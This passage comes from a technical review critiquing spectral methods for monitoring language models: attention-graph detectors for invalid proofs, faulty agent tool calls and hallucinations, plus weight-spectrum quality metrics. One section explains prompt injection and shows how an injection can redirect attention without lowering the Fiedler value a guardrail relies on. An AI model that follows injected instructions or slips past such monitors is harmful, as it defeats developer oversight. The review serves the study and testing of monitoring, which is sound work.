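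The new labels are a problem because Noël corrected Lean's rejections only where the spectral method disagreed with them. Noël examined proofs that Lean had rejected but the spectral method had classified as valid, and found that many were mathematically sound. One of them showed that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and Lean rejected it only because the check ran out of time. Correcting such labels is reasonable, but rejected proofs that the spectral method also classified as invalid kept their labels. Lean may have run out of time on some of those too.

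Each correction turned one of the method's errors into a success, and together they raise its accuracy at a fixed threshold by 7 to 11 percentage points. After the corrections, the labels also depended on which model processed the proofs. Of the same 454 proofs, 187 are labeled valid for Qwen2.5-7B and 205 for Llama-3.2-1B.

### Holding the author fixed

Noël ran two controls for authorship. One uses only model-written proofs and compares 16 of the relabelled ones with 16 that contain real errors. The Fiedler value in the final layer separates the two groups with a d of 1.30, but the other summaries show no significant difference. This control is also partly circular, because the valid proofs are ones that the spectral method had already classified as valid.

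In the other, much better control, Noël made 40 damaged versions of human proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average HFER in the final layer rose from 0.331 to 0.378, with a d of 1.10. Under the bell-curve assumption, that is an AUROC of about 0.78, well below the 0.98 of the main comparison but clearly above chance. Since the style hardly changes, this is the best evidence that the summaries respond to a proof's content, though they may not respond to its logic. An out-of-place lemma also makes a text less predictable, which a much simpler measure could detect.

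On the main dataset, the log-probability that a model assigns to a proof is a simpler measure than the spectral score and does slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.979 compared with 0.962. The order reverses when choosing among candidate proofs, where the spectral score picks a correct proof 34.2% of the time and log-probability 29.8%. AUROC compares proofs of different problems, so separating human from model writing raises a score's AUROC, which makes the reversal less surprising. Choosing a candidate means comparing attempts at the same problem, which is closer to how someone searching for a proof would use the score.

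The signal is also weaker outside Lean. Noël had Llama-3.2-1B read 227 informal solutions to mathematics problems, of which 53 were valid. The best summary was now the Fiedler value in layer 14, with a d of 0.78. A threshold on it classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, but calling every solution invalid would have been right for 76.6%. On a balanced subset of 98 solutions, the threshold's accuracy was 68.4%.

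Noël argues that the graph spectrum captures more than simple attention statistics do. In Llama-3.1-8B, HFER has a d of 3.00, compared with 1.76 for the best of three simple statistics, the average of the largest attention weights. But the simple statistics are averaged over all heads and layers, while the HFER figure comes from a well-chosen layer. HFER also uses hidden states, so its advantage may have little to do with the eigenvectors. A fair test would keep the hidden states and replace the attention graph with an arbitrary one.

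### Explanations that don't fit the measurements

Noël attributes Mistral-7B's reliance on smoothness to its sliding window, which limits each token to the most recent 4,096 tokens. But about four fifths of the proofs are shorter than 400 tokens, so the window excludes nothing in them and the model computes the same attention it would without one. The window may still have influenced the weights during training on longer texts. Phi-3.5-mini also gives its strongest signal through late-layer smoothness, even though Noël lists it as a model with full attention.

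A second explanation, from Noël, is that induction heads, the copying heads that topological divergence often relies on, produce the signature of valid reasoning. When Noël disabled the strongest ones in Llama-3.1-8B, the Fiedler value rose in layers 4 to 10, which Noël interprets as a loss of connectivity. But a higher Fiedler value means better connectivity, and elsewhere in the same study it is a sign of a valid proof. The experiment does show that induction heads affect the spectrum, but disabling any head would do so by changing the average.

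Some of the published values also can't come from the published formulas. Smoothness must lie between 0 and 1, yet its average for invalid proofs is 1.012 in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B and −0.144 in one layer of Phi-3.5-mini. A value above 1 requires negative energy, which is impossible without negative edge weights. Some Fiedler values are too high for a causal mask, as in Noël's 2025 paper. The average for valid proofs in layer 0 of Llama-3.2-1B is 0.536, which is possible only for texts of fewer than 16 tokens. The code evidently computes something different, so its results may still separate valid from invalid proofs, but the published formulas can't be used to interpret them.

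The difference between valid and invalid proofs can also change direction from one layer to another. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs have lower spectral entropy than invalid ones in layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) but higher entropy in layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). Thresholds don't transfer between models, and accuracy fell to about 50% when Noël tried to reuse them. Noël estimates that applying the method to a new model takes about 50 labelled examples, so "training-free" means only that the method has few parameters to fit.

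### Wrong tool calls

An AI agent uses external software by writing a tool call, which contains a function name and its arguments. A call can have the correct format and still name a function that doesn't exist or transfer the wrong amount of money. In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) tries to detect such errors with the same four summaries, so that a bad call can be stopped before it runs.

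The main experiment uses 1,000 calls from each of three models on a public dataset. Between 20.0% and 21.7% of the calls were wrong. In another set of 1,000, Llama-3.1-8B made calls about finance, and 61.3% were wrong. Recall is the share of wrong calls that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged calls that are wrong. Dividing the number of wrong calls caught by the precision gives the total number flagged:

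| Detector | Wrong calls caught | Recall | Precision | Calls flagged out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B, smoothness in layer 26** | 213 of 217 | 98.2% | 23.6% | about 900 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, five summaries** | 212 of 217 | 97.7% | 34.0% | about 620 |
| **Mistral-7B, entropy in layer 3** | 196 of 207 | 94.7% | 22.0% | about 890 |
| **Mistral-7B, five summaries** | 170 of 207 | 82.1% | 60.5% | about 280 |
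| **Llama-3.1-8B on finance, three summaries** | 528 of 613 | 86.1% | 81.0% | about 650 |

The table suggests that the detector's recall of 98.2%, which Noël presents as the most striking result, comes largely from flagging most calls. The detector flags about 900 of the 1,000 calls, including nearly 90% of the correct ones. Flagging 900 calls at random would catch about 90% of the wrong ones with a precision of 21.7%. The detector's AUROC is 0.541, barely above chance. The high recall is therefore weak evidence for Noël's inference that a hallucinating model undergoes something like a physical change of state.

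Combining several summaries works much better. The five-summary detector for Mistral-7B has an AUROC of 0.900 and flags about 14% of the correct calls. On finance, its precision is 81.0%, partly because most of the calls there were wrong, and it flags about a third of the correct ones.

Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's output is under the model's own predictions, had an AUROC of 0.79 for Mistral-7B, nearly equal to the best single-layer spectral summary's 0.804. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, perplexity scored 0.28 because calls with lower perplexity were more often wrong. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.72, still below the best spectral summary's 0.812. The spectral summaries therefore seem to improve on perplexity, though how much depends on the model.

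With four summaries in each of 32 layers, there are more than 250 million ways to choose five. The recall figures also count every wrong call in the dataset, so it is hard to know how much of the accuracy comes from choosing features that happened to suit these calls.

### Attention or hidden states?

A later comparison avoids this problem by keeping separate test data. In *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (2026), Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues worked with researchers at Amazon to train detectors for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They put all examples with the same correct call on the same side of the train-test split, so a detector couldn't succeed by memorising a template. Each dataset had 750 to 1,000 examples, 15% of which were kept for testing.

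One detector takes hidden states from eight layers (the vector at the function name, the average over the arguments and the vector at the closing symbol) and feeds them to a small neural network. The other two use five spectral summaries of attention. The layer-by-layer detector gives every layer's values to a set of decision trees (or, for Qwen, a logistic regression). The trajectory detector first reduces each summary to statistics across layers, such as its mean and slope.

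Some of the summaries keep their earlier names but are defined differently. Spectral entropy now measures the spread of the eigenvalues instead of the spread of the hidden states' energy, and a high smoothness index now means that connected tokens differ. The fifth summary, called energy, is the sum of the eigenvalues. In a causal model, this equals the number of tokens minus their total self-attention. For "the cat sat", that is 3 − 1.6 = 1.4. Energy therefore grows with the length of the text, so the detector can easily infer length from it.

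| Model | Hidden states | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| **Gemma 4 2B** | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| **Qwen2.5-3B** | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| **Phi-4 Mini (3.8B)** | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| **Phi-4 (14B)** | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

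Noël and colleagues' data are too thin to support their precise rule for choosing a detector by model size. They recommend the layer-by-layer detector for models up to 3 billion parameters or from 14 billion, and the trajectory detector at 8 billion. Wherever a spectral detector scores higher than the hidden-state detector, the two confidence intervals overlap. At 8 billion parameters, for example, the intervals are 0.831–0.935 for the spectral detector and 0.778–0.911 for the hidden-state detector. Even if we ignore this uncertainty, the hidden-state detector scores higher on three of the four models up to 3 billion parameters.

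Their own test within the Llama family points the other way. With about 437 examples per model and eight layers for every detector, hidden states won at every size:

| Model | Hidden states | Attention, layer by layer | Attention, trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | 0.886 | 0.570 | 0.552 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 0.919 | 0.665 | 0.612 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.916 | 0.839 | 0.719 |

The restriction to eight layers hurts the spectral detectors most, since it leaves the layer-by-layer detector with only 40 inputs. Noël and colleagues emphasise that these detectors improve steadily as models get larger, but in the main comparison the layer-by-layer score falls from 0.957 at 3 billion parameters to 0.870 at 8 billion. They attribute this to overfitting, since the detector classified every training example correctly, but overfitting results from limited training data rather than from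 a property of large models.

The trajectory detector's failure on Phi-4 Mini (0.432) also lacks a good explanation. Noël and colleagues attribute it to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. They write that this sharing makes rows of the attention matrix identical or correlated, which makes the Laplacian nearly singular. But the heads in a group still have different queries, and sharing keys between heads doesn't make rows within one head's matrix identical. The paper also says that all three Llama models use grouped-query attention, yet the trajectory detector scored 0.856 to 0.896 on them in the main comparison.

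Combining attention with hidden states never clearly helped. The combined detector scored between 0.020 below and 0.004 above the better single detector. The attention and hidden-state detectors appear to find mostly the same errors, but with so few test examples, a small gain could easily go unnoticed.

On a harder benchmark of 500 examples with several tool calls each, the results again varied by model. For Llama-3.1-8B, attention scored 0.842 and hidden states 0.679, while for Qwen2.5-3B they scored 0.742 and 0.800. If a monitor has access to both, testing both on its own model is worthwhile. Hidden states are easier to obtain.

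### Must an injected instruction lower the Fiedler value?

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in the text a model processes, hoping the model will follow them instead of the developer's. Most spectral detectors rely on an observed correlation, but *Spectral Guardrails* claims to prove that a successful injection must collapse the connectivity of the attention graph, as measured by the Fiedler value.

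This can't be true of every causal attention graph. The four-token pair is a counterexample if token 2 is an injected instruction. An attack that changes a head's attention from A′ to A makes token 4 attend more to the injected instruction than to the developer's, but the Fiedler value stays at 0.414. A proof therefore needs an extra assumption about how an injection changes attention.

One such assumption is that the later text almost stops attending to the system prompt. Suppose the system prompt has s of the text's n tokens, and each later token gives the whole prompt at most ε of its attention. Symmetrisation halves these weights, so the edges between the two parts have a total weight of at most (n − s)ε/2. The Fiedler value is at most this total times n/(s(n − s)), which comes to

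nε/(2s).

If the system prompt makes up half the text, the Fiedler value can't exceed ε. An injection that isolates the prompt this thoroughly must therefore lower the Fiedler value if it was above ε before.

Attention sinks make the assumption unrealistic for many heads, because the first token is usually part of the system prompt or comes just before it. Suppose every later token gives at least 0.8 of its attention to the first token. After symmetrisation, edges of weight at least 0.4 connect the first token to all the others, forming a star. A star with edges of weight 0.4 has a Fiedler value of 0.4, and adding edges or weight cannot lower it. The causal mask also keeps the Fiedler value of a long text from rising much above 0.5. However an injection redirects the rest of each token's attention, the Fiedler value stays between 0.4 and about 0.5, so the model could ignore the developer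 completely without the value collapsing.

The experiments in *Spectral Guardrails* are better than the theory. The paper's detector is a logistic regression on several spectral summaries from every layer, and it achieves AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99 across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. On the benchmark where vocabulary is least predictive, it scores 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a classifier that uses only word frequencies. It also beats DeBERTa-v3, a language model used as a text classifier, on two of three benchmarks.

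But a classifier with many inputs can succeed even if the Fiedler value never falls. The classifier is also only slightly better than word frequencies, and attention depends on the words too, so it may be detecting unusual text rather than a change in the model's behaviour. A test of the theorem would compare injections that the model obeyed with similar ones that it ignored, and check whether the Fiedler value fell only when the model obeyed.

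Reading the attention weights directly is a more natural way to find an injection. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues) shows that certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one, and it presents a detector that tracks this shift without any training. In the four-token pair, such a detector would measure a drop in token 4's weight on the system instruction from 0.4 to 0.2, which the Laplacian's eigenvalues do not reflect. The detector needs the position of the original instruction, which a developer who wrote that instruction has.

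*RAP-ID*, by Yang, Peng and colleagues, starts from a different assumption, that an attack inevitably shows "impostor" behaviour in the model's internal states. If attackers can see a detector, any claim that they can't avoid its signal should be tested against attacks designed to avoid it.

### Using the whole spectrum

The Fiedler value is one eigenvalue out of hundreds, so a detector might improve by using more of them. In *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, Khazem (2026) summarises all the eigenvalues of each layer's Laplacian with formulas from physics. The method, Free-Energy Signatures, uses the same symmetrised and averaged attention as Noël's method but does not use hidden states.

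It treats the eigenvalues as energy levels. For a chosen number β, the partition function is

Z(β) = Σ e^(−βλₖ),

and the free energy is −(1/β) log Z(β). For "the cat sat", the eigenvalues are 0, 0.568 and 0.832. At β = 1, Z is 1 + 0.567 + 0.435 = 2.00 and the free energy is −0.69. At β = 10, Z is 1.004, because the larger eigenvalues hardly count any more. Small values of β thus describe the whole spectrum, and large ones describe its lower end.

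Dividing each term by Z gives a set of probabilities. Khazem also records their entropy and the heat capacity, which is β² times the variance of the eigenvalues under these probabilities. To compute a fourth quantity, the spectral form factor, Khazem represents each eigenvalue λ as an arrow of length 1 at the angle tλ and squares the length of the average arrow. The result depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. Computing the first three quantities at 20 values of β and the fourth at 30 values of t gives 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a model with 32 layers. A logistic regression then uses these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong.

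Khazem proves that the partition function, if known exactly over a range of β that includes 0, determines every eigenvalue. Twenty values give only an approximation. Even exact knowledge of the function would reveal only the eigenvalues, so all these numbers are identical for A and A′. They also depend directly on text length, because when β is close to 0, every term is close to 1 and Z nearly equals the number of tokens.

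Khazem tested the method on six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and six datasets, the last two of which consist of mathematics problems. The AUROCs, averaged over models, were:

| Dataset | Free-Energy Signatures | Best other spectral method | Best token-probability method | Free-Energy Signatures moved to new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TruthfulQA** | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.846 |
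| **HaluEval** | 0.860 | 0.830 | 0.560 | 0.824 |
| **TriviaQA** | 0.790 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.838 |
| **NQ-Open** | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.824 |
| **GSM8K** | 0.720 | 0.700 | 0.583 | 0.827 |
| **MATH-500** | 0.683 | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.840 |

The overall average is 0.763, compared with 0.739 for Noël's four summaries and 0.698 for a version of LapEigvals. Keeping more of the spectrum therefore more than makes up for leaving out hidden states, but the gain over Noël's summaries is only 0.024, and the method uses 90 numbers per layer instead of four. On HaluEval, the method's best dataset, Dahlem and colleagues had reached 0.96 using only the length of the answer.

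Khazem also proposes a score that needs no labelled answers. It is based on the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues, dividing the smaller of two neighbouring gaps by the larger. This ratio averages about 0.536 for many large random matrices, whose eigenvalues are rarely very close together, and about 0.386 for independently placed numbers, which often are. Khazem finds that spectra for correct answers to factual questions look more like those of random matrices, while spectra for hallucinated answers look more like independently placed numbers. The relation reverses on the two mathematics datasets, so a monitor would need some labelled answers to learn which direction applies. The score's average AUROC is 0.71.

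The theorem that accompanies this score guarantees very little. It sets a lower limit on the AUROC, equal to the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, divided by the largest possible score, minus an allowance for sample size. The measured differences are 0.06 to 0.31, so this lower limit is at most 0.31. Any score has an AUROC of at least 0.5 if we correctly choose whether high or low values indicate a correct answer.

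The last column of the table gives the scores when Khazem trained the classifier on Llama-3-8B and tested it on the five other models. On five of the six datasets, these scores are higher than those of classifiers trained and tested on the same model, by as much as 0.157 on MATH-500. Accuracy normally drops when a classifier is moved to another model, and in tests by Deng and colleagues, a version of LapEigvals fell to chance. The classifier also takes 2,880 inputs, but the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B produces only 2,520, so it can't run there without some adjustment. Until someone explains or reproduces these transfer results, the same-model average of 0.763 is the safer estimate of how well the whole spectrum works.

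## Heavy-tailed weight spectra and the quality of training

Some researchers use the spectra of a model's weight matrices, which stay fixed once training ends, to judge how well the model was trained. The method needs no test data. Training starts from random weights, so the researchers compare each spectrum with that of a random matrix.

### The Marchenko-Pastur law

Let W be a matrix with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ². The eigenvalues of WᵀW/N are the squared singular values of W divided by N. If the columns of W were exactly perpendicular and equally long, all these eigenvalues would be equal. Random columns are only nearly perpendicular, and the small overlaps between them add up, so the eigenvalues spread out. As the matrix grows with Q = N/M fixed, their density approaches the Marchenko-Pastur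 law,

ρ(λ) = Q/(2πσ²λ) × √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)),

between the edges λ± = σ²(1 ± 1/√Q)², and it is zero outside them.

With σ² = 1, the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 4 for a square random matrix, and between 0.25 and 2.25 for one with four times as many rows as columns. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) puts the expected overshoot past the upper edge at no more than about 0.02 for matrices with at least 400 columns. An eigenvalue far beyond the edge is therefore strong evidence that the weights are no longer independent random numbers.

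Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a 1990s network that recognises handwritten digits, and examined a layer with 2,450 rows and 500 columns. Most of the layer's 500 eigenvalues still fitted the law, with an upper edge at about 3.5, but separate spikes reached almost 25. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer of AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, no choice of σ² gave a good fit, and the eigenvalue density fell gradually with no visible edge.

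A density that falls this slowly is called heavy-tailed. Martin and Mahoney attribute the tail to correlations that training creates among the weights. In their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation, it is a sign that the network has learned structure at many scales. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025) point out in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* that the individual weights don't become extreme. Shuffling the entries of a trained matrix should therefore bring back a spectrum close to the Marchenko-Pastur law, even though the values stay the same.

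### Fitting the tail exponent

The tail exponent, α, describes how fast the density falls. The model is a power law, ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for eigenvalues above some starting point λ_min. Doubling the eigenvalue divides the density by 4 if α is 2, and by 64 if α is 6. With n eigenvalues in the tail, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min).

For a tail of eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, the logarithms sum to 4.16 and α is 1.96. For 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, they sum to 0.99 and α is 5.0. Multiplying all the eigenvalues by the same number does not change α, so it depends on the shape of the tail and not on the size of the weights.

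The estimate of α depends heavily on the starting point, λ_min, which determines which eigenvalues count as the tail. WeightWatcher, the software that most of this research uses, chooses the λ_min that minimizes the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. Even with the right λ_min, the estimate has a standard error of about (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. For an α of 4 and 50 tail eigenvalues, that is 0.42.

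Martin and Mahoney trust the estimator of α only between about 1.5 and 3.5. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, give a range of 2 to 4 and treat much higher values as a sign that the power law fits badly. The software returns a value even when there is no power law to fit. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) fitted α to 10,000 random matrices of width 512, which have no power-law tail, and got an average of 11.0.

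The usual rule of thumb is that a well-trained layer has an α between 2 and 6, while a value below 2 indicates overfitting and a value above 6 indicates too little training. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this rule to Martin and Mahoney's work. Martin and colleagues are somewhat stricter. They expect values between 2 and 4 in well-trained networks and regard values far above 6 as a warning.

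The argument behind the range comes from statistical physics. Systems near a critical point, such as a magnet about to lose its magnetism, have correlations at every scale, and measurements of them follow power laws. By analogy, a lower α should mean that a layer has captured correlations over more scales. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) argues that α = 2 marks a boundary between generalising and overfitting. That value is a mathematical boundary, because a power law without an upper cutoff has a finite mean only if α exceeds 2. Below 2, the few largest eigenvalues dominate the total, so a few directions account for most of what the layer does, but this dominance doesn't show that the layer has memorised its training data.

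An untrained layer can count as well trained by this measure. Of the 10,000 random matrices of this size that Mason-Williams and colleagues generated, 16.6% had an α between 2 and 6, the range for well-trained layers. For matrices of width 768, the share was 8.0%.

### Early evidence

The first large tests used weighted alpha, which multiplies each layer's α by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue and averages the results. Martin and Mahoney found in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) that lower weighted alpha correlated with higher test accuracy in nearly every class of pretrained network they examined.

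Martin and colleagues then extended the analysis to hundreds of models. For four series of image classifiers, two of which had only four or five models, they compared weighted alpha with accuracy using Kendall's tau, which is −1 if the model with the lower weighted alpha is always more accurate. Tau ranged from −0.89 to −1.0. But the largest eigenvalue alone, averaged on a logarithmic scale, did equally well in three series and only slightly worse in the fourth (−0.79 against −0.89). Much of the success of weighted alpha may therefore have come from the size of the weights rather than the shape of the tail.

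Martin and colleagues compare OpenAI's first GPT, which they describe as trained on deficient data, with the smallest GPT-2, which has the same number of layers but was trained on better data. GPT had many layers with unusually high values of α, as the theory predicts for a poorly trained model. Weighted alpha, however, ranked the two models in the wrong order, at 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2. Martin and colleagues therefore recommend plain α for spotting poor training and weighted alpha for ranking good models. This is a reasonable response to the data, but a user has to know roughly how good a model is before choosing the metric.

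### A random-matrix model of heavy tails

If the individual weights aren't extreme, the heavy tail must have another source. Hodgkinson and colleagues look for it in how strongly the eigenvalues repel each other.

A symmetric matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c) shows why the eigenvalues of random matrices are rarely very close together. The gap between its two eigenvalues is √((a − c)² + 4b²), which is zero only if a equals c and b is zero, and both are much less likely to happen together than one alone. If the matrix has to be diagonal, b is always zero, so the gap closes whenever a equals c and the eigenvalues no longer repel each other. In general, the more structure restricts a matrix's eigenvectors, the weaker the repulsion.

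Hodgkinson and colleagues represent this with a parameter κ. The joint density of N eigenvalues contains the factor |λᵢ − λⱼ|^(κ/N) for each pair, so two eigenvalues are unlikely to lie close together when κ is large. The spectrum approaches the Marchenko-Pastur law as κ grows without limit, and its tails get heavier as κ approaches 0. They call the resulting family the high-temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution.

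The model of training behind this has three separate sources of heavy tails: correlations in the data, a lower "temperature" (less randomness in the optimiser) and eigenvectors that are less random. Data can't be the only source, because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents. When Hodgkinson and colleagues trained a small version of AlexNet with different batch sizes, the distribution reproduced the whole range of observed shapes, from nearly random to heavy-tailed, with values of κ from infinity down to 0.001.

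But α is not one of the model's parameters. If γ is the number of columns divided by the number of rows and β sets the scale, the density of a weight matrix's large eigenvalues is proportional to

x^(κ/(2γ) + κ/2 − 1) × e^(−βx).

Since κ is positive, the exponent of x is always above −1. A density that falls like x^(−2) or x^(−6) must therefore get its steepness from the exponential factor, and that steepness increases along the curve. If this model is right, the fitted α depends largely on where the software starts the tail. Hodgkinson and colleagues also say it is premature to link their parameters precisely to generalisation (performance on new data).

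### A free energy from the final layer

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, try to supply that link. They divide a network into its final layer, with weights W, and the earlier layers, which turn each input into a vector of features. The outputs are ΦW, where the matrix Φ holds the features of all n training examples. Features are good if randomly chosen final weights would have a relatively high chance of fitting the training data. The negative logarithm of this chance is the Bayes free energy, so better features have lower free energy.

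Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues show that W is enough if it is the smallest set of weights that fits every training example exactly. For m outputs, the free energy is then, apart from terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data,

F = (r/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/r),

where r sets how strongly the formula penalises large weights. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, and the determinant is their product. The first term therefore grows with the size of the weights, while the second grows when some direction has almost no weight.

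Choosing the r that minimises F gives a simpler form:

F = 1.42 + ½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean).

If two eigenvalues are both 1, their arithmetic and geometric means are equal and the free energy F is 1.42. Eigenvalues of 4 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 2.5 and a geometric mean of 2, so F is 1.53. For 100 and 0.01, F is 3.37. F is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, which is the opposite of a heavy-tailed spectrum.

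The paper's own theory is coherent, but it also doesn't support the simple rule that heavier tails mean better training. In the high-temperature distribution, when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the free energy has a minimum at a particular ratio of κ to β. Once the spectrum has reached that ratio, a larger κ lowers the free energy further. Wilson and colleagues say a larger κ makes the tail heavier, which is true if β stays fixed. But if the ratio stays fixed, β grows with κ, and their formulas for the moments show that the average eigenvalue stays the same while the variance falls, so the spectrum gets narrower. In the limit it becomes the Marchenko-Pastur law. They acknowledge this limit and reply that random weights can't fit a complicated training set, so the best trained weights are those that fit the data while staying as close to the law as possible.

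Its assumptions also match language models poorly. The derivation assumes squared error and an exact fit to the training data, but Wilson and colleagues note that large language models often don't reach zero loss. A language model also usually has more possible output tokens than feature dimensions, which makes the determinant of WᵀW zero. In that case, Wilson and colleagues use WWᵀ instead, but warn that the result isn't directly comparable between models with different numbers of dimensions.

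The formula still tracks performance to some extent. Across six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the rank correlation between free energy and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was −0.66. Across six Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, was −0.77. With only six models in each comparison, correlations at least this negative would occur about 9% of the time for Pythia and 5% for Qwen3.5 even if free energy and accuracy were unrelated. Larger models in a family also tend to be more accurate, so the number of parameters is an alternative predictor.

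The evidence from image classifiers covers more models. Wilson and colleagues compared free energy with the older metrics on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy, and a good metric should be close to −1:

| Models | Free energy | Weighted alpha | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three series from the 2020 study, original weights** | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |
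| **Newer weights, no dropout, no vision transformers** | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| **Models with dropout before the final layer** | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| **Vision transformers** | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Plain α never correlates usefully with accuracy, and in three of the four groups a higher α goes with better accuracy. Weighted alpha works well on the original weights from the 2020 study, but its correlation has the wrong sign on the newer ones. Free energy is the best of the three on the newer weights, but it fails on vision transformers and on models trained with dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Wilson and colleagues suggest reasons for both failures, but a user who has only the weights may not know whether training used dropout.

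The most impressive correlations come from following one network through training. The correlation between free energy and test loss was 0.986 for Pythia-1B, 0.965 for Pythia-12B, and 0.927 and 0.984 for the image classifier ResNet50 on two datasets. However, Wilson and colleagues set r for these curves from the weights at the point where test error was lowest, so the calculation used test data after all. Setting r from the current weights instead gave very poor correlations on the image classifiers, though both choices worked on the language models.

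Free energy tracks performance less consistently in the layers that produce attention. Wilson and colleagues also applied the formula to the query-key weights of the Pythia models. It tracked performance well in every layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the relation was strongly reversed in most layers of the 12-billion-parameter model.

### Rescaled and re-randomised layers

Mason-Williams and colleagues object to the whole approach. They argue that a measure of quality should give the same score to two networks that compute the same function, so they look for changes to the weights that alter the metrics without altering the function.

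Rescaling is the simplest way to change the spectrum without changing the function. Suppose a network has two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying the first matrix by a positive number b multiplies the ReLU's output by b, and dividing the second matrix by b undoes this. With b = 10, the eigenvalues for the first matrix become 100 times as large and those for the second 100 times as small, but the network's outputs stay the same. Rescaling can therefore make the largest eigenvalue, the sum of the eigenvalues and a layer's weighted alpha arbitrarily high or low. It does not change plain α, which doesn't depend on the eigenvalues' scale.

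They add that averaging over layers doesn't help. That claim is too strong for Martin and colleagues' averages, which use logarithms, because the logarithms of 100 and 1/100 cancel. Weighted alpha still changes unless both layers have the same α, because it multiplies each layer's logarithm by that layer's α. The free energy of a single matrix doesn't change under rescaling if r is chosen afresh for that matrix.

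To test α itself, Mason-Williams and colleagues changed one layer of a trained network at a time. They either restored its weights from before training (re-initialising) or drew new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomising). They did this with 100 small networks that recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with an average accuracy of 96.8%. The average losses in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

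| Layer | Re-initialised | Re-randomised |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| **2** | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| **3** | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| **4** | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| **5** | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| **6** | 7.0 | 86.8 |

Resetting layer 3, 4 or 5 to its initial random weights hardly affects the network's performance, but giving any layer new random weights reduces its accuracy to chance. Both sets of weights come from the same distribution and have similar values of α. The other layers evidently adapted to the directions in the initial weights. The spectrum doesn't depend on those directions, so α can't distinguish a working network from a broken one here.

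In larger models, even replacing a layer's weights with random ones often does little damage. GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large have average α values of 3.87 and 4.01, well inside the good range. Mason-Williams and colleagues re-randomised each layer ten times and measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text. Performance often barely changed, although most re-randomised layers had an α far outside that range. The rank correlations between α and performance were −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large.

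Those two correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Every replaced layer is random, so the correlations don't test whether α distinguishes well-trained from badly trained layers. Within one layer, α varies from draw to draw mainly because a power law doesn't fit a random spectrum, and nobody would expect this variation to predict performance.

A defender of α can also point out that re-randomising a layer is not an exact symmetry. The new model computes a different function, whose answers are similar to the original's but sometimes not very close. In Pythia-1B, which predicts 47.7% of tokens correctly, re-randomising one layer's query, key and value weights lowered the average accuracy to 41.6%. Re-randomising the first matrix of a multi-layer perceptron lowered it to 32.2%. In both cases the average α rose to about 30.

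Moreover, the high α is arguably correct, because the layer no longer contains anything learned in training. If the model works almost as well without what the layer had learned, the model didn't need it, which is useful to know when choosing layers to compress. The experiment refutes the claim that every layer of a good model must have a good α, but a very high α may still indicate a layer with little learned structure.

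This reply doesn't apply to an experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues, who trained their networks properly. Any matrix W can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. They fixed singular values that gave every layer a chosen α and trained only the directions. Networks with alphas of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 and 18 to 20 all reached similar accuracy on MNIST, about 90% for the group with the highest alphas. So a network can learn this task with any of these alphas.

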